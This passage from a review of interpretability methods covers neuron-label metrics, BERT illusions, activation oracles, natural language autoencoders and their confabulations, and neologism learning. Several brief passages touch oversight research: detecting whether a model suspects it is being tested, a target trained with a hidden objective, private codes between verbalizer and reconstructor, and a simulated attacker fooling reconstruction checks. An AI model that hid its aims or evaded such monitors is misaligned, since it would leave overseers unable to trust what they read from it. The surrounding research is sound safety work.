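Labels that cover a random half of a concept are artificial, but the results were essentially the same when the researchers replaced the random additions with real broader categories. They also tested units whose concepts they already knew, measuring how consistently each formula ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation over all inputs did best, at 0.88, while correlation on top and random inputs reached 0.66. The researchers describe passing the checks as a minimum requirement, and all of these scores concern only what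 activates a unit.

### Asking people about more than the top images

Computing a correlation over all inputs requires knowing which inputs contain the concept. Paying people to check 50,000 images for one label would cost about $600. *Beyond Top Activations* reduces the cost about 40-fold in two ways.

The first is to choose the images carefully. Most concepts are rare, so a small random sample might contain no examples at all. The researchers use SigLIP, an image-text model similar to CLIP, to estimate whether each image contains the concept. They then select images more often if the activation and the estimate both differ greatly from their averages. To correct for this, they reduce each image's weight by the same factor that its chance of selection was raised, so an image made ten times as likely to be selected counts a tenth as much.

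The second is to allow for mistakes by the raters, who were wrong about 23% of the time. Suppose a concept appears in 5% of images, and two of three raters say they see it in a particular image. A majority vote would count it as present. Two yes votes and one no are 0.77/0.23, or about 3.3, times as likely if the concept is present as if it is absent. The prior odds are 5 to 95, so by Bayes' rule the probability that it is present is about 15%. Even three yes votes raise it only to about 66%. The researchers use these probabilities instead of majority votes, and in their main analysis they replace the fixed 5% with SigLIP's estimates.

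One study compared five labelling methods on 100 neurons in each of two image classifiers, with 180 images per label and three raters per image. The study cost $2,160. Linear Explanations, which fits a label to a neuron's whole activation range, ranked first. MAIA and another method that relies on language models did no better than simpler methods. Their labels varied more in quality. The labels were also often too specific because both methods focus on the strongest activations.

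The comparison may favour Linear Explanations, because the version tested used SigLIP to choose its labels and SigLIP's estimates also contributed to the probabilities in the comparison. When the researchers left those estimates out, Linear Explanations still came first, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect was no longer statistically significant.

The low scores are more worrying than the ranking. The best average correlations were only about 0.2, so a typical label accounts for about 4% of the variation in its neuron's activation. Rater errors probably lower that figure, and a single concept cannot describe a polysemantic neuron well, but these labels are still far from complete descriptions.

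### One neuron, several apparent meanings

Precision and recall depend on the inputs used to measure them. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how much the choice of inputs can matter in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, on about 625,000 sentences from questions on the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels.

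On the Quora questions, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer asked about the meaning of songs. On one Wikipedia set, the top sentences described events and began with a date. In the novels, they were about people taking things out of pockets, coats or briefcases. Someone with only one of these collections could have written a confident label and checked it against hundreds of similar sentences without discovering that it didn't fit the other collections.

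To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sentences had been chosen. The sets came from 25 neurons, 33 random directions in activation space and 29 random draws.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Strongest activations of a neuron | 80% |
| Strongest activations along a random direction | 82% |
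| At random | 14% |

The neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns each across the four collections. Random directions seemed as meaningful as neurons, so a clear pattern among a direction's top sentences is no evidence that the direction is special. By contrast, in the image network that Bau and colleagues studied, randomly rotating the axes removed most of the matches with concepts.

The researchers attribute the illusion to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together in activation space, and each collection occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction in a collection are therefore likely to be close together and to have something in common. The pattern they share describes that part of the collection and may not hold elsewhere.

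Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every label on several collections. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) partly addresses this concern. It studies neurons that promote one particular next token, which should behave more consistently, and draws its examples from a varied collection. The strongest examples for each case came from at least two of that collection's sources. According to the paper, the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations came from only one kind of text. Sampling from every part of the activation range doesn't solve this problem if all the samples come from one kind of text.

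### Good scores for an untrained network

If a label's score shows that a network has learned a concept, labels for an untrained network should score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on each trained model and on versions with random weights. Some of these versions kept the trained model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each token, and others had random embeddings too. As a control, they gave the trained model new random noise in place of every token, so a repeated word had a different input each time.

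For each autoencoder, a Llama model labelled 100 randomly chosen features and scored the labels by fuzzing. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones.

The labels for the random networks may still have been accurate. A random network turns the same word into similar activations each time, and most words are absent from most texts. A sparse autoencoder can therefore find a feature that activates on a single word, and "the word 'bicycle'" would be an accurate label for it. When Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each feature, those in the random networks tended to respond to only one or a few. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, but fuzzing does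 not give a higher score for that.

A high average score can therefore reflect regularities in the text instead of anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing the results with those from the same pipeline run on a random network, and measuring how abstract the features are.

*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for comparing sparse autoencoders, found slightly higher label scores for a trained model than for a random one. It also points out that its tests were designed to compare autoencoders on the same model, not to compare different models. This supports using the scores to choose between autoencoders, but not treating them as evidence that a network has learned the concepts in the labels.

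*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) found a difference between trained and random networks. Its feature scores averaged 0.76 to 0.84 in three trained language models and 0.60 to 0.68 in random versions of them. When it searched the random networks without starting from a given concept, it found only one feature in 600 attempts, and that feature made no sense. The two results are compatible because this study used the networks' own dimensions instead of sparse autoencoders. Information about single words may be scattered across the dimensions of a random network, where an autoencoder can collect it.

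Another possible check is to train several autoencoders from different random starting points and see which features reappear. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) again found high detection scores for a random GPT-2, whose features did not reappear across runs. This check can therefore catch features that a label score would pass. But as Lamsiyah and colleagues note, a feature that reappears in every run can still have the wrong label.

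### Tests with known answers

Nobody knows the correct label for most hidden units, which makes it hard to tell a bad label from a bad test. One solution is to build units whose meaning is known. FIND, a benchmark that Schwettmann and colleagues published in 2023, consists of artificial functions that imitate parts of a network, each with a correct description. The functions work on numbers or text, and some have complications such as noise or a region where they behave differently. A labelling system tries inputs, observes the outputs and writes a description, which the benchmark compares with the correct one. Descriptions by language models tended to capture a function's overall behaviour but miss local details, which in a real unit could be the rare inputs on which the label fails. The weakness is that artificial functions may be tidier than anything in a trained network.

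*CoSy* tests labels for real neurons in image networks by generating pictures of the labelled concept, and Ji and colleagues later used generated pictures too. The content of these pictures is known, even though the neuron's true meaning is not. CoSy compares the neuron's activations on them with its activations on ordinary pictures. But both of its formulas, a form of AUC and the difference in mean activation, failed the missing-labels test of Oikarinen and colleagues. A good CoSy score means that the labelled concept activates the neuron, but other concepts may activate it too.

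Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, match each feature to a concept that people have marked in images, then test the match on pairs of artificial images that differ in only one attribute. If a feature stands for red wings, changing only the colour of a bird's wings should change its activation. A feature that tracks the bird's head would fail, even if it had matched "red wings" perfectly in ordinary photographs. The researchers found that, for autoencoders trained on two image models, adding features could make responses to the intended change less reliable.

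## Translating a whole activation into prose

The labels described so far each name one unit. But when a language model processes a text, every layer produces an activation for each token, which is a list of thousands of numbers. An activation can encode many things at once, such as the topic, the tone, the grammar of the sentence and a guess about the next word. A sparse autoencoder can split it into features, but someone then has to label each feature and piece the labels together. Researchers have also tried training a second language model to describe the whole activation in prose.

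The logit lens, an older tool, doesn't use a second model. It lists the tokens that a whole activation most promotes, as vocabulary projection does for a single unit. However, many ideas need more than one token to express. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, give a model a sentence that describes a black hole without naming it. Token-level tools can find "black", but that could also begin "black coffee". Their method builds phrases from such fragments and scores each one against the activation. Across five models, it ranked the right phrase in its top ten in 37% or 55% of tests, depending on which token-level tool it started from. Unlike a sentence, a list of phrases doesn't show how the ideas relate.

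### Readers trained on questions with known answers

LatentQA, a method by Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt, trains a language model to answer questions about activations. The researchers control the prompt that produces the activations, which gives them correct answers to train on. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) gives an example in which the prompt ensures that an assistant will talk about quantum mechanics. The model being trained receives activations from the conversation and a question about how the assistant engages the user, and it learns to answer that the assistant presents paradoxes involving quantum mechanics.

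In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) extended the training to more varied tasks, including yes/no questions and predicting the text around an activation. They found that the resulting oracles could handle kinds of task that were not in their training. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) explains how such an oracle takes in an activation. The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder token, and after the second layer the program rescales the activation and adds it to the oracle's own activation at that token's position. The oracle then answers the question in ordinary text.

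Researchers can train these activation readers only on cases where they already know the answer, and the question can suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some oracles with a simple method, rewording a question shifted the scores by about 10% in either direction. One oracle, asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, produced an unrelated, made-up story about a memorable brand name.

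### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no questions or known answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the method in May 2026 at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models. Like a sparse autoencoder, an NLA compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a few short paragraphs of English. It consists of two language models, both adapted from copies of the model under study, which is called the target:

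- The verbalizer turns an activation into text. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector, and the activation, suitably rescaled, takes the place of one token's embedding.
- The reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. It has only the target's layers up to the one the activation came from, followed by a learned linear step.

The verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model, which has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so at first it writes nonsense. For a warm start, the researchers cut texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize what a language model would need to represent there to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the activations at the cut-off points, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. Claude sees only the text, so the summaries are guesses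 about what the activations contain.

Training on the summaries then gives way to reinforcement learning, which rewards some of a model's outputs more than others. In the versions for openly available models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of one activation, and the reconstructor turns each into an estimate of that activation. Training makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions like the one that gave the closest estimate. The reconstructor also learns to make better estimates from the verbalizer's current descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its warm-start style. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved.

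With *h* for the activation, *z* for the description and AR(*z*) for the reconstruction, training minimises the average squared distance

*L* = E‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖².

The researchers report the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − *L* / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²,

where *h̄* is the average activation. An FVE of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. All activations are first rescaled to length 1.

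Suppose there are two activations, (1, 0) from a text about bicycles and (0, 1) from a text about cats. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each is at a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.6) for the bicycle text and (0, 1) for the cat text, the squared errors are 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.4 and 0. The average error is 0.2, so the FVE is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6.

The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. However, a high FVE does not require a good description. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the original text, and it reached an FVE of 0.64 on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B.

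NLAs also require a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token becomes impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Reusing an NLA across versions of a model can save some compute. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that NLAs lose little FVE when applied to lightly fine-tuned versions of their target model.

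### Evidence that the descriptions track the model

The best evidence comes from editing a description and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it tended to complete with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit several times. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other to get a direction Δ. They then steered the model by changing its activation at the line break:

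*h* → *h* + α‖*h*‖ Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength. With a strong enough push, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". Steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The push might have made the word "mouse" more likely, whatever the model had planned. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but a hidden instruction contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers edited the description to replace the reward with a penalty and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random push of the same kind. However, the original behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's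 public interface.

The descriptions have also led researchers to facts they could check elsewhere. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and before any obvious cue in the question. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

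The researchers built five tests of whether another model could recover known information from the descriptions, and scores on all five rose during training. But on the classification test, the Opus 4.6 NLA improved only from 83% to 86%, so it had nearly all of that ability after the warm start. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so they are useful for comparing NLAs but do not show that NLAs reveal anything the text does not.

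### Confabulation

The descriptions also contain confabulations, which are claims unsupported by the text the model was reading. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives an example from the couplet, in which the NLA's description quotes "Wearing my white jacket", a phrase that appears nowhere in the prompt. For a text about Korean historical records, another description names the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a source the text does not mention.

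Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model check such claims against the text. A substantial share were false, and that share stayed roughly the same during training. Claims about the general theme were true more often than names or quotations, as were claims that reappeared at several neighbouring tokens compared with those that appeared once. Anthropic therefore advises users to read for themes and to confirm findings by other methods.

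Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that confabulation increased as reconstruction improved. They repeated the training on three openly available models. The share of unsupported claims and the share of text they occupied rose by up to 11 percentage points after the warm start. Lek and colleagues also tested the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for public use. One judge model answered classification questions from the description alone, and another compared each claim with the source text:

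| Target model | Classification accuracy | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79% | 93% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85% | 83% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 86% | 76% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83% | 76% |

The two columns are compatible because a description can get a detail wrong and still convey the right theme. For example, a description that names the wrong Korean chronicle still lets a reader classify the text as history. The right-hand column also includes claims that the text neither states nor rules out, so it is not a rate of outright falsehood. Still, a reader who relied on a single claim from one of these descriptions would usually be relying on one that the text does not support.

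One study found a flat rate and the other a rising one, which may be because they used different models and judges. Neither found that the rate fell with further training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had thought it might, because deleting a true claim from a description damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one.

### Why the training permits false claims

The reward depends only on the distance between two lists of numbers. Suppose a text mentions a bicycle but no colours or buildings, and the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.6) for both "a red bicycle outside a bakery" and "a blue bicycle outside a bank". Both descriptions earn the same reward. The reward does not discourage these invented details, and the warm start taught the verbalizer to include such details because the summary instructions encouraged specific examples from the text.

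A false detail can earn a higher reward than a vague but true one. One text in the study by Lek and colleagues gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the NLA's description included "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong, but two of the surnames resemble the real one, and may have brought the reconstruction closer to the original activation than "an unusual surname" would have.

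Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested how much specific details matter by replacing each of 1,517 specific claims from one of Anthropic's released NLAs with a false alternative and rerunning the reconstructor. Only about 2% of the changes noticeably worsened the reconstruction. This is a lower bound, since the test often missed information that was known to be present. Paraphrasing a description did little harm, but hiding its content words ruined the reconstruction, so the score depended mostly on the gist. Probes also had trouble reading specific facts from the activations, which suggests that many of the details were not there.

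Denamganaï uses a thought experiment to prove the more general result that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that the words mean what a reader takes them to mean. If the words "bicycle" and "cat" were swapped in every description, and the reconstructor swapped them back before it started, every reconstruction would stay the same, and so would the FVE. But a person reading the descriptions would misunderstand every mention of either.

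The warm start and the style penalty make such a wholesale swap unlikely, but smaller private codes can develop. Dingeto trained NLAs on artificial stories whose content was known exactly. In all five standard runs, the reconstructor came to depend on false wording. A separately trained reconstructor mostly ignored that wording, so the wording carried information only between the two models that had trained together. Results for the released and Claude NLAs are more reassuring. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly. Denamganaï found signs of private conventions in the NLA for Gemma-3-12B but not in the one for Qwen2.5-7B.

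Training also doesn't require a description to rule out a similar but false account. To test whether the descriptions can, Denamganaï wrote a short true account of each of about 95 conversations per model, then made false versions by changing one or two claims. A judge model had to rank the true account above the false ones. On a scale where 0% is the score with shuffled evidence and 100% is a perfect ranking, the judge scored 12% with the Qwen NLA's descriptions and about 25% with Gemma's. With the conversations themselves, it scored 92–100%. Replacing the descriptions with an activation oracle's answers raised the score only to 19%. But when the task was to match an account to the right conversation, methods using the Qwen NLA scored 58–74%. The descriptions are much better for identifying the conversation the model was reading than for telling true claims about it from false ones.

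### Identifying an activation and explaining it

Anyone can check the descriptions' claims about the text, but their claims about what the model is doing are harder to verify. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the reconstruction score cannot support these claims at all. They imagine a description stating that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the activation, and if that is all the reconstructor needs, deleting the second part leaves the score unchanged. Replacing the second part with a false explanation, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only to the extent that the new words change the reconstruction.

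A researcher could distinguish between the two accounts by changing the activation, because each implies different behaviour after the change. The accounts differ in the same way as the input and output sides of a label, but an NLA's description mixes both sides in one fluent paragraph that gets a single score.

In the steering experiments, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" did change the rhyme, which seems to answer this objection. Šekrst and Geld accept the results but say the support comes from the steering, not from the reconstruction score. They also propose a weaker reading of the reward experiment. The edit shows that the activation affects which number the model chooses, but the activation might represent the task instructions or a tendency to give certain answers rather than a belief about what is rewarded. They raise the same concern about Anthropic's use of NLAs to detect whether a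 model suspects that it is being tested. The measure rises on test prompts and falls when researchers make the prompts more realistic, but an activation that only responded to artificial wording would behave the same way.

The objection has less force against the case studies by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who treated NLA descriptions as hypotheses and checked them by other methods. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge this, but they worry that such checks are hardest to run in the cases that matter most, such as when a model hides its aims. They recommend reporting what identifies an activation separately from what explains it, and marking every explanation as a hypothesis until it passes an intervention test. They also recommend reporting the rate of confabulation among checkable claims as a minimum error rate for the rest. The reconstructor makes the intervention test fairly easy to run, because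 anyone can edit a claim, compute the resulting direction and steer the model with it.

### Whose knowledge the description contains

A verbalizer is a language model with knowledge of its own, so a correct statement might come from the verbalizer instead of the activation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two older kinds of reader, one trained on LatentQA and another called Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a language model without any training. The first test used a standard set of questions, such as which currency a country uses. With activations from Llama 3.1 8B, the LatentQA reader averaged 64% and Patchscopes 38%. The same language model also averaged 64% when it read the original text and the question without activations. Success on these questions therefore does not show that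 a reader has learned anything about the target.

For a stricter test, Li and colleagues trained the target on facts about invented people that the reader had never seen. At first, people's countries and tastes matched what their names would suggest, and the LatentQA reader named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, its accuracy fell to 3%, and its answers fitted the original facts better than the shuffled ones the target had learned, so it had apparently been guessing from the names. When both the names and the facts were pure fantasy, both readers scored zero on every question.

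The activations may have carried little of this information. In a later version with at most ten possible answers per question, a probe trained directly on the activations was right only 18–38% of the time. But this does not easily explain the reverse experiment, in which Li and colleagues taught the fantasy facts to the reader and not to the target. The target's activations could not contain those facts, yet the LatentQA reader still gave the "correct" answer 12–45% of the time. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, but even to guess among invented answers, the reader had to use its own knowledge.

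Li and colleagues did not test NLAs. An NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of its target, so at first both have learned the same information. This makes the problem less harmful but harder to detect. A description might correctly state something the target has learned but that is not in the activation at that token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in one of their audits, where the target had learned about its hidden objective from invented documents. The NLA's training texts did not include those documents, but its starting weights had already been trained on them.

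### Changing the reconstruction reward

The reconstructor's single best guess cannot reflect everything a description rules out. Lek and colleagues illustrate this with four equally likely activations of length 1, pointing right, left, up and down. A description that correctly says the activation is horizontal eliminates half the possibilities, but the reconstructor must still choose one direction. If it chooses the rightward one, the squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2. The best possible average without the description is also 2, so the description does not reduce the average error even though it is informative.

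Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the description and a noisy copy of the activation, from which it must remove the noise. Suppose the noisy copy lies midway between right and up. The best estimate without the description is a compromise between the two, but the description lets the reconstructor rule out up and move its estimate towards right. The verbalizer's reward depends on how well the reconstructor removes the noise, summed over many noise levels, so the verbalizer now gets credit for what its description excludes.

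Lek and colleagues compared Flow-NLA with standard NLAs that they had trained themselves:

| Target model | Classification, standard | Classification, Flow-NLA | Unsupported claims, standard | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80% | 80% | 84% | 72% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84% | 84% | 78% | 61% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 78% | 78% | 81% | 73% |

Flow-NLA's descriptions were just as useful for classification and contained fewer unsupported claims. They also had about 35–50% fewer writing defects, such as contradictions and unfinished sentences. But 61–73% of the claims were still unsupported, about the same as after the warm start. The new reward mostly prevents training from making confabulation worse. It doesn't check claims against the text, so it can reward a false claim that helps remove the noise.

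### More input and a reward for accuracy

Bazzani and Mossing changed both what the verbalizer reads and what it is rewarded for. A standard NLA reads one layer at one token, but some information may be easier to find in other layers or at other tokens. Their version, for Qwen3-8B, reads 28 layers, plus a learned weighted average of the activations at earlier tokens. The reconstructor still rebuilds only one layer. Reading more layers made the verbalizer better at detecting concepts the researchers had inserted at an early layer. The average over earlier tokens helped it date old books from their prose, but made little difference on other tests.

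To reduce false claims, the researchers added a second reward near the end of training. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original text and several possible continuations, then scored each description from 1 to 9 for accuracy. After 50 steps with this reward, the descriptions' claims about the text were substantially more accurate. The only clear loss was that the verbalizer became less sensitive to inserted concepts.

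The timing of this reward matters because, when the researchers applied it throughout training, the verbalizer avoided false claims by becoming vague. For a text announcing a Korean-language event at Cornell, the standard NLA's description placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola, while the description from the NLA trained with the reward throughout mentioned only an academic event in a "likely university setting". The reward also covers only claims about the text and its likely continuation, so it does not directly discourage false claims about the model's reasoning.

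Training for longer did not reliably help either. Results on all of Bazzani and Mossing's tests improved during the first 100 steps. After that, the descriptions became worse at dating books and at naming the method the model had used to solve a mathematics problem, even though the reconstructions kept improving. The researchers suggest that the descriptions may lose information useful to a person as they gain information more useful to the reconstructor. Using the FVE alone to decide when to stop training could therefore produce a less informative NLA.

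### Training the target to be readable

Dingeto leaves the verbalizer's training alone and changes the target. The method, decodability supervision, adds small linear classifiers to the target while it trains. Each one reads an activation and predicts something known about the text, such as whether a certain word has appeared recently. The target minimises

*L*_LM + *w* · *L*_heads,

where *L*_LM is its ordinary loss for predicting the next token, *L*_heads is the classifiers' loss and *w* sets how much the classifiers count. The target thus learns to keep the chosen information in a form that a simple probe can read. Unlike a concept bottleneck, it does not have to base its answers on that information.

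On the artificial stories, NLAs for targets trained this way output the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small real language model. When the verbalizer's output included a chosen word as part of the text, it was correct 44–46% of the time, compared with about 6% for an ordinary version of the model. New probes identified the same words much more reliably than the verbalizer did.

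Dingeto therefore recommends using a probe to check the verbalizer's claims. On Pythia, the probe separated true claims from false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 on the ordinary model. Dingeto then simulated an attacker who replaced true words in a description with false ones, choosing the replacements that least harmed the reconstruction score. The replacements barely changed the score, but the probe still detected them with an AUC of 0.95. On the ordinary model, the probe's AUC fell to 0.51, which is no better than chance.

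Of these repairs, this one provides the strongest check on individual claims, but its scope is narrow. Someone has to decide in advance what should stay readable, and for words outside the chosen set, the probe did no better on the specially trained model than on the ordinary one. Developers also have to build the method into training and maintain it, because the information becomes harder to read within a few hundred steps of further training without the classifiers. Readable information may also have little effect on what the model does. Changing the activations that held the chosen information barely affected Pythia's behaviour.

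## Learned concepts that have no existing name

All the methods so far, including natural language autoencoders, describe activations in words that people already have. But a network may group its inputs in a way that no existing word describes. Suppose a unit activates on prams, shopping trolleys and sledges but not on bicycles or cars. A program choosing from a fixed list might label it "wheels". Someone who read that label would think they understood the unit, but would wrongly expect it to activate on a bicycle and not on a sledge.

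"Things people push or pull along" would describe that unit fairly well, but other concepts may be impossible to describe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still counts these as concepts and calls the search for them underexplored.

Researchers may keep finding familiar concepts in neural networks partly because the usual methods cannot find unnamed ones. As Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Xeno-Interpretability*, a probe needs labelled examples and Network Dissection needs a list of concepts. Sparse autoencoders need neither, but they are usually judged by whether their features can be given readable labels. Finding familiar concepts is therefore weak evidence about the rest of a network. Pierucci and colleagues also distinguish locating a representation from interpreting it. Researchers can find a direction,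 record when it is active and test what changing it does without knowing what it represents.

Pierucci and colleagues argue mathematically that real networks allow far more distinctions than anyone could describe. A network with *N* possible internal states allows 2^*N* yes/no distinctions between them, so ten states allow 1,024. But most of these distinctions are arbitrary groupings that the network never uses, and Pierucci and colleagues leave open whether trained models use any that people cannot express.

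A chess network that plays at grandmaster level provides suggestive evidence that networks learn concepts people have not named. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports that the network's early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but its deeper layers did so with only 50–65%. The researchers describe this as a drift towards alien representations, though the deeper layers could instead hold the same concepts in a form that is harder to read.

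### The argument for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, treat interpretability as a communication problem. They assume that human and machine concepts differ, even where they seem to match. People often coin a word for a new concept they need to discuss, such as "doomscrolling", and the researchers think we should do the same for machine concepts.

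Giving a learned concept a new name would discourage people from assuming that it matches a familiar one. OpenAI found a neuron whose activation tracked the sentiment of a text reasonably well, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept sentiment_M, with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. People can also combine new words with existing ones, as they do with "house" in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

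One objection is that larger models will come to share our concepts. Hewitt and colleagues expect models' concepts to diverge from ours once models surpass people, because such models will know things that people don't. Another objection is that existing words can describe anything if the description is long enough. They accept that this may be true, but reply that long descriptions are too cumbersome to use in conversation. Their title suggests that we can't understand AI with our existing vocabulary, but if they are right about long descriptions, it is only harder.

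### Training a new word into a language model

One method adds a token to a language model's vocabulary and trains only that token's embedding. The rest of the model stays fixed, so its behavior is unchanged on prompts without the new token.

Each training example has a prompt that uses the word, a chosen response that shows the concept and a rejected response that does not. Let *c* and *r* be the amounts by which training has raised the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. The loss in later experiments is

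*L* = −log σ(β(*c* − *r*)) − log σ(β*c*),

where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The first term falls as the word favours the chosen response over the rejected one. The second falls as the chosen response itself becomes more likely.

In their first demonstrations, Hewitt and colleagues taught Google's Gemma model new words for two human concepts. One word made it much better at writing responses of a requested length. The other made its responses more varied, which they tested with a game of guessing a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the number within ten attempts 69% of the time, since 1 − (8/9)¹⁰ is 0.69. Gemma kept guessing 5 or 7, so it found the number only about 20% of the time even after 100 attempts. It succeeded far more often with the new word.

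The researchers meant a third word, good_M, to teach people a machine concept. They had Gemma score its own responses, then trained the word on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Gemma wrote an effusive tiramisu recipe when they asked for an "extremely good_M" one, but refused on safety grounds when they asked for one that was "extremely not good_M". The refusal fits the low scores Gemma often gave to refusals. On average, Gemma gave "extremely good_M" responses 3.8 out of 5 and "extremely not good_M" responses 3.2, so the word had captured some of its preferences.

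In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple concepts, including flattery, short answers and wrong answers. The new words closed an average of 92% of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples. The researchers also asked the model what each word meant and put its answer into the prompt in place of the word. Longer descriptions, which another model compiled from these answers, closed 83% of the gap, compared with 39% for the best single-word synonyms.

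Some of the synonyms made little sense to people. Gemma's synonym for a word that produced one-sentence answers was "lack". When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average response shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4.

All seven concepts already had ordinary names. A harder concept was "responses that Gemini considers more probable than a reference response", which people can define but would struggle to recognise. When prompted with a new word for this concept, Gemma produced such responses 67% of the time, compared with 28% when prompted with five examples instead.

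For concepts that are easy to state, a new word may add little. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, compared new words with plain instructions in Mistral 7B:

| Method | Gap closed, short answers | Gap closed, answers for children |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 95% | 86% |
| New word | 96% | 69% |
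| Both new words together | 85% | 23% |

The last row is a problem for the argument that new words combine well, although Hewitt and colleagues had more success with combinations.

These experiments tested how models respond to new words, not whether people learned anything from the words. The words also do not label units in the network, because the training examples define them by the model's responses. Researchers could link a word to a particular unit by choosing examples based on how strongly they activate that unit.

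### Finding new chess concepts in AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts inside AlphaZero's neural network and taught them to people without naming them. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. It combines the network with a search through possible sequences of moves.

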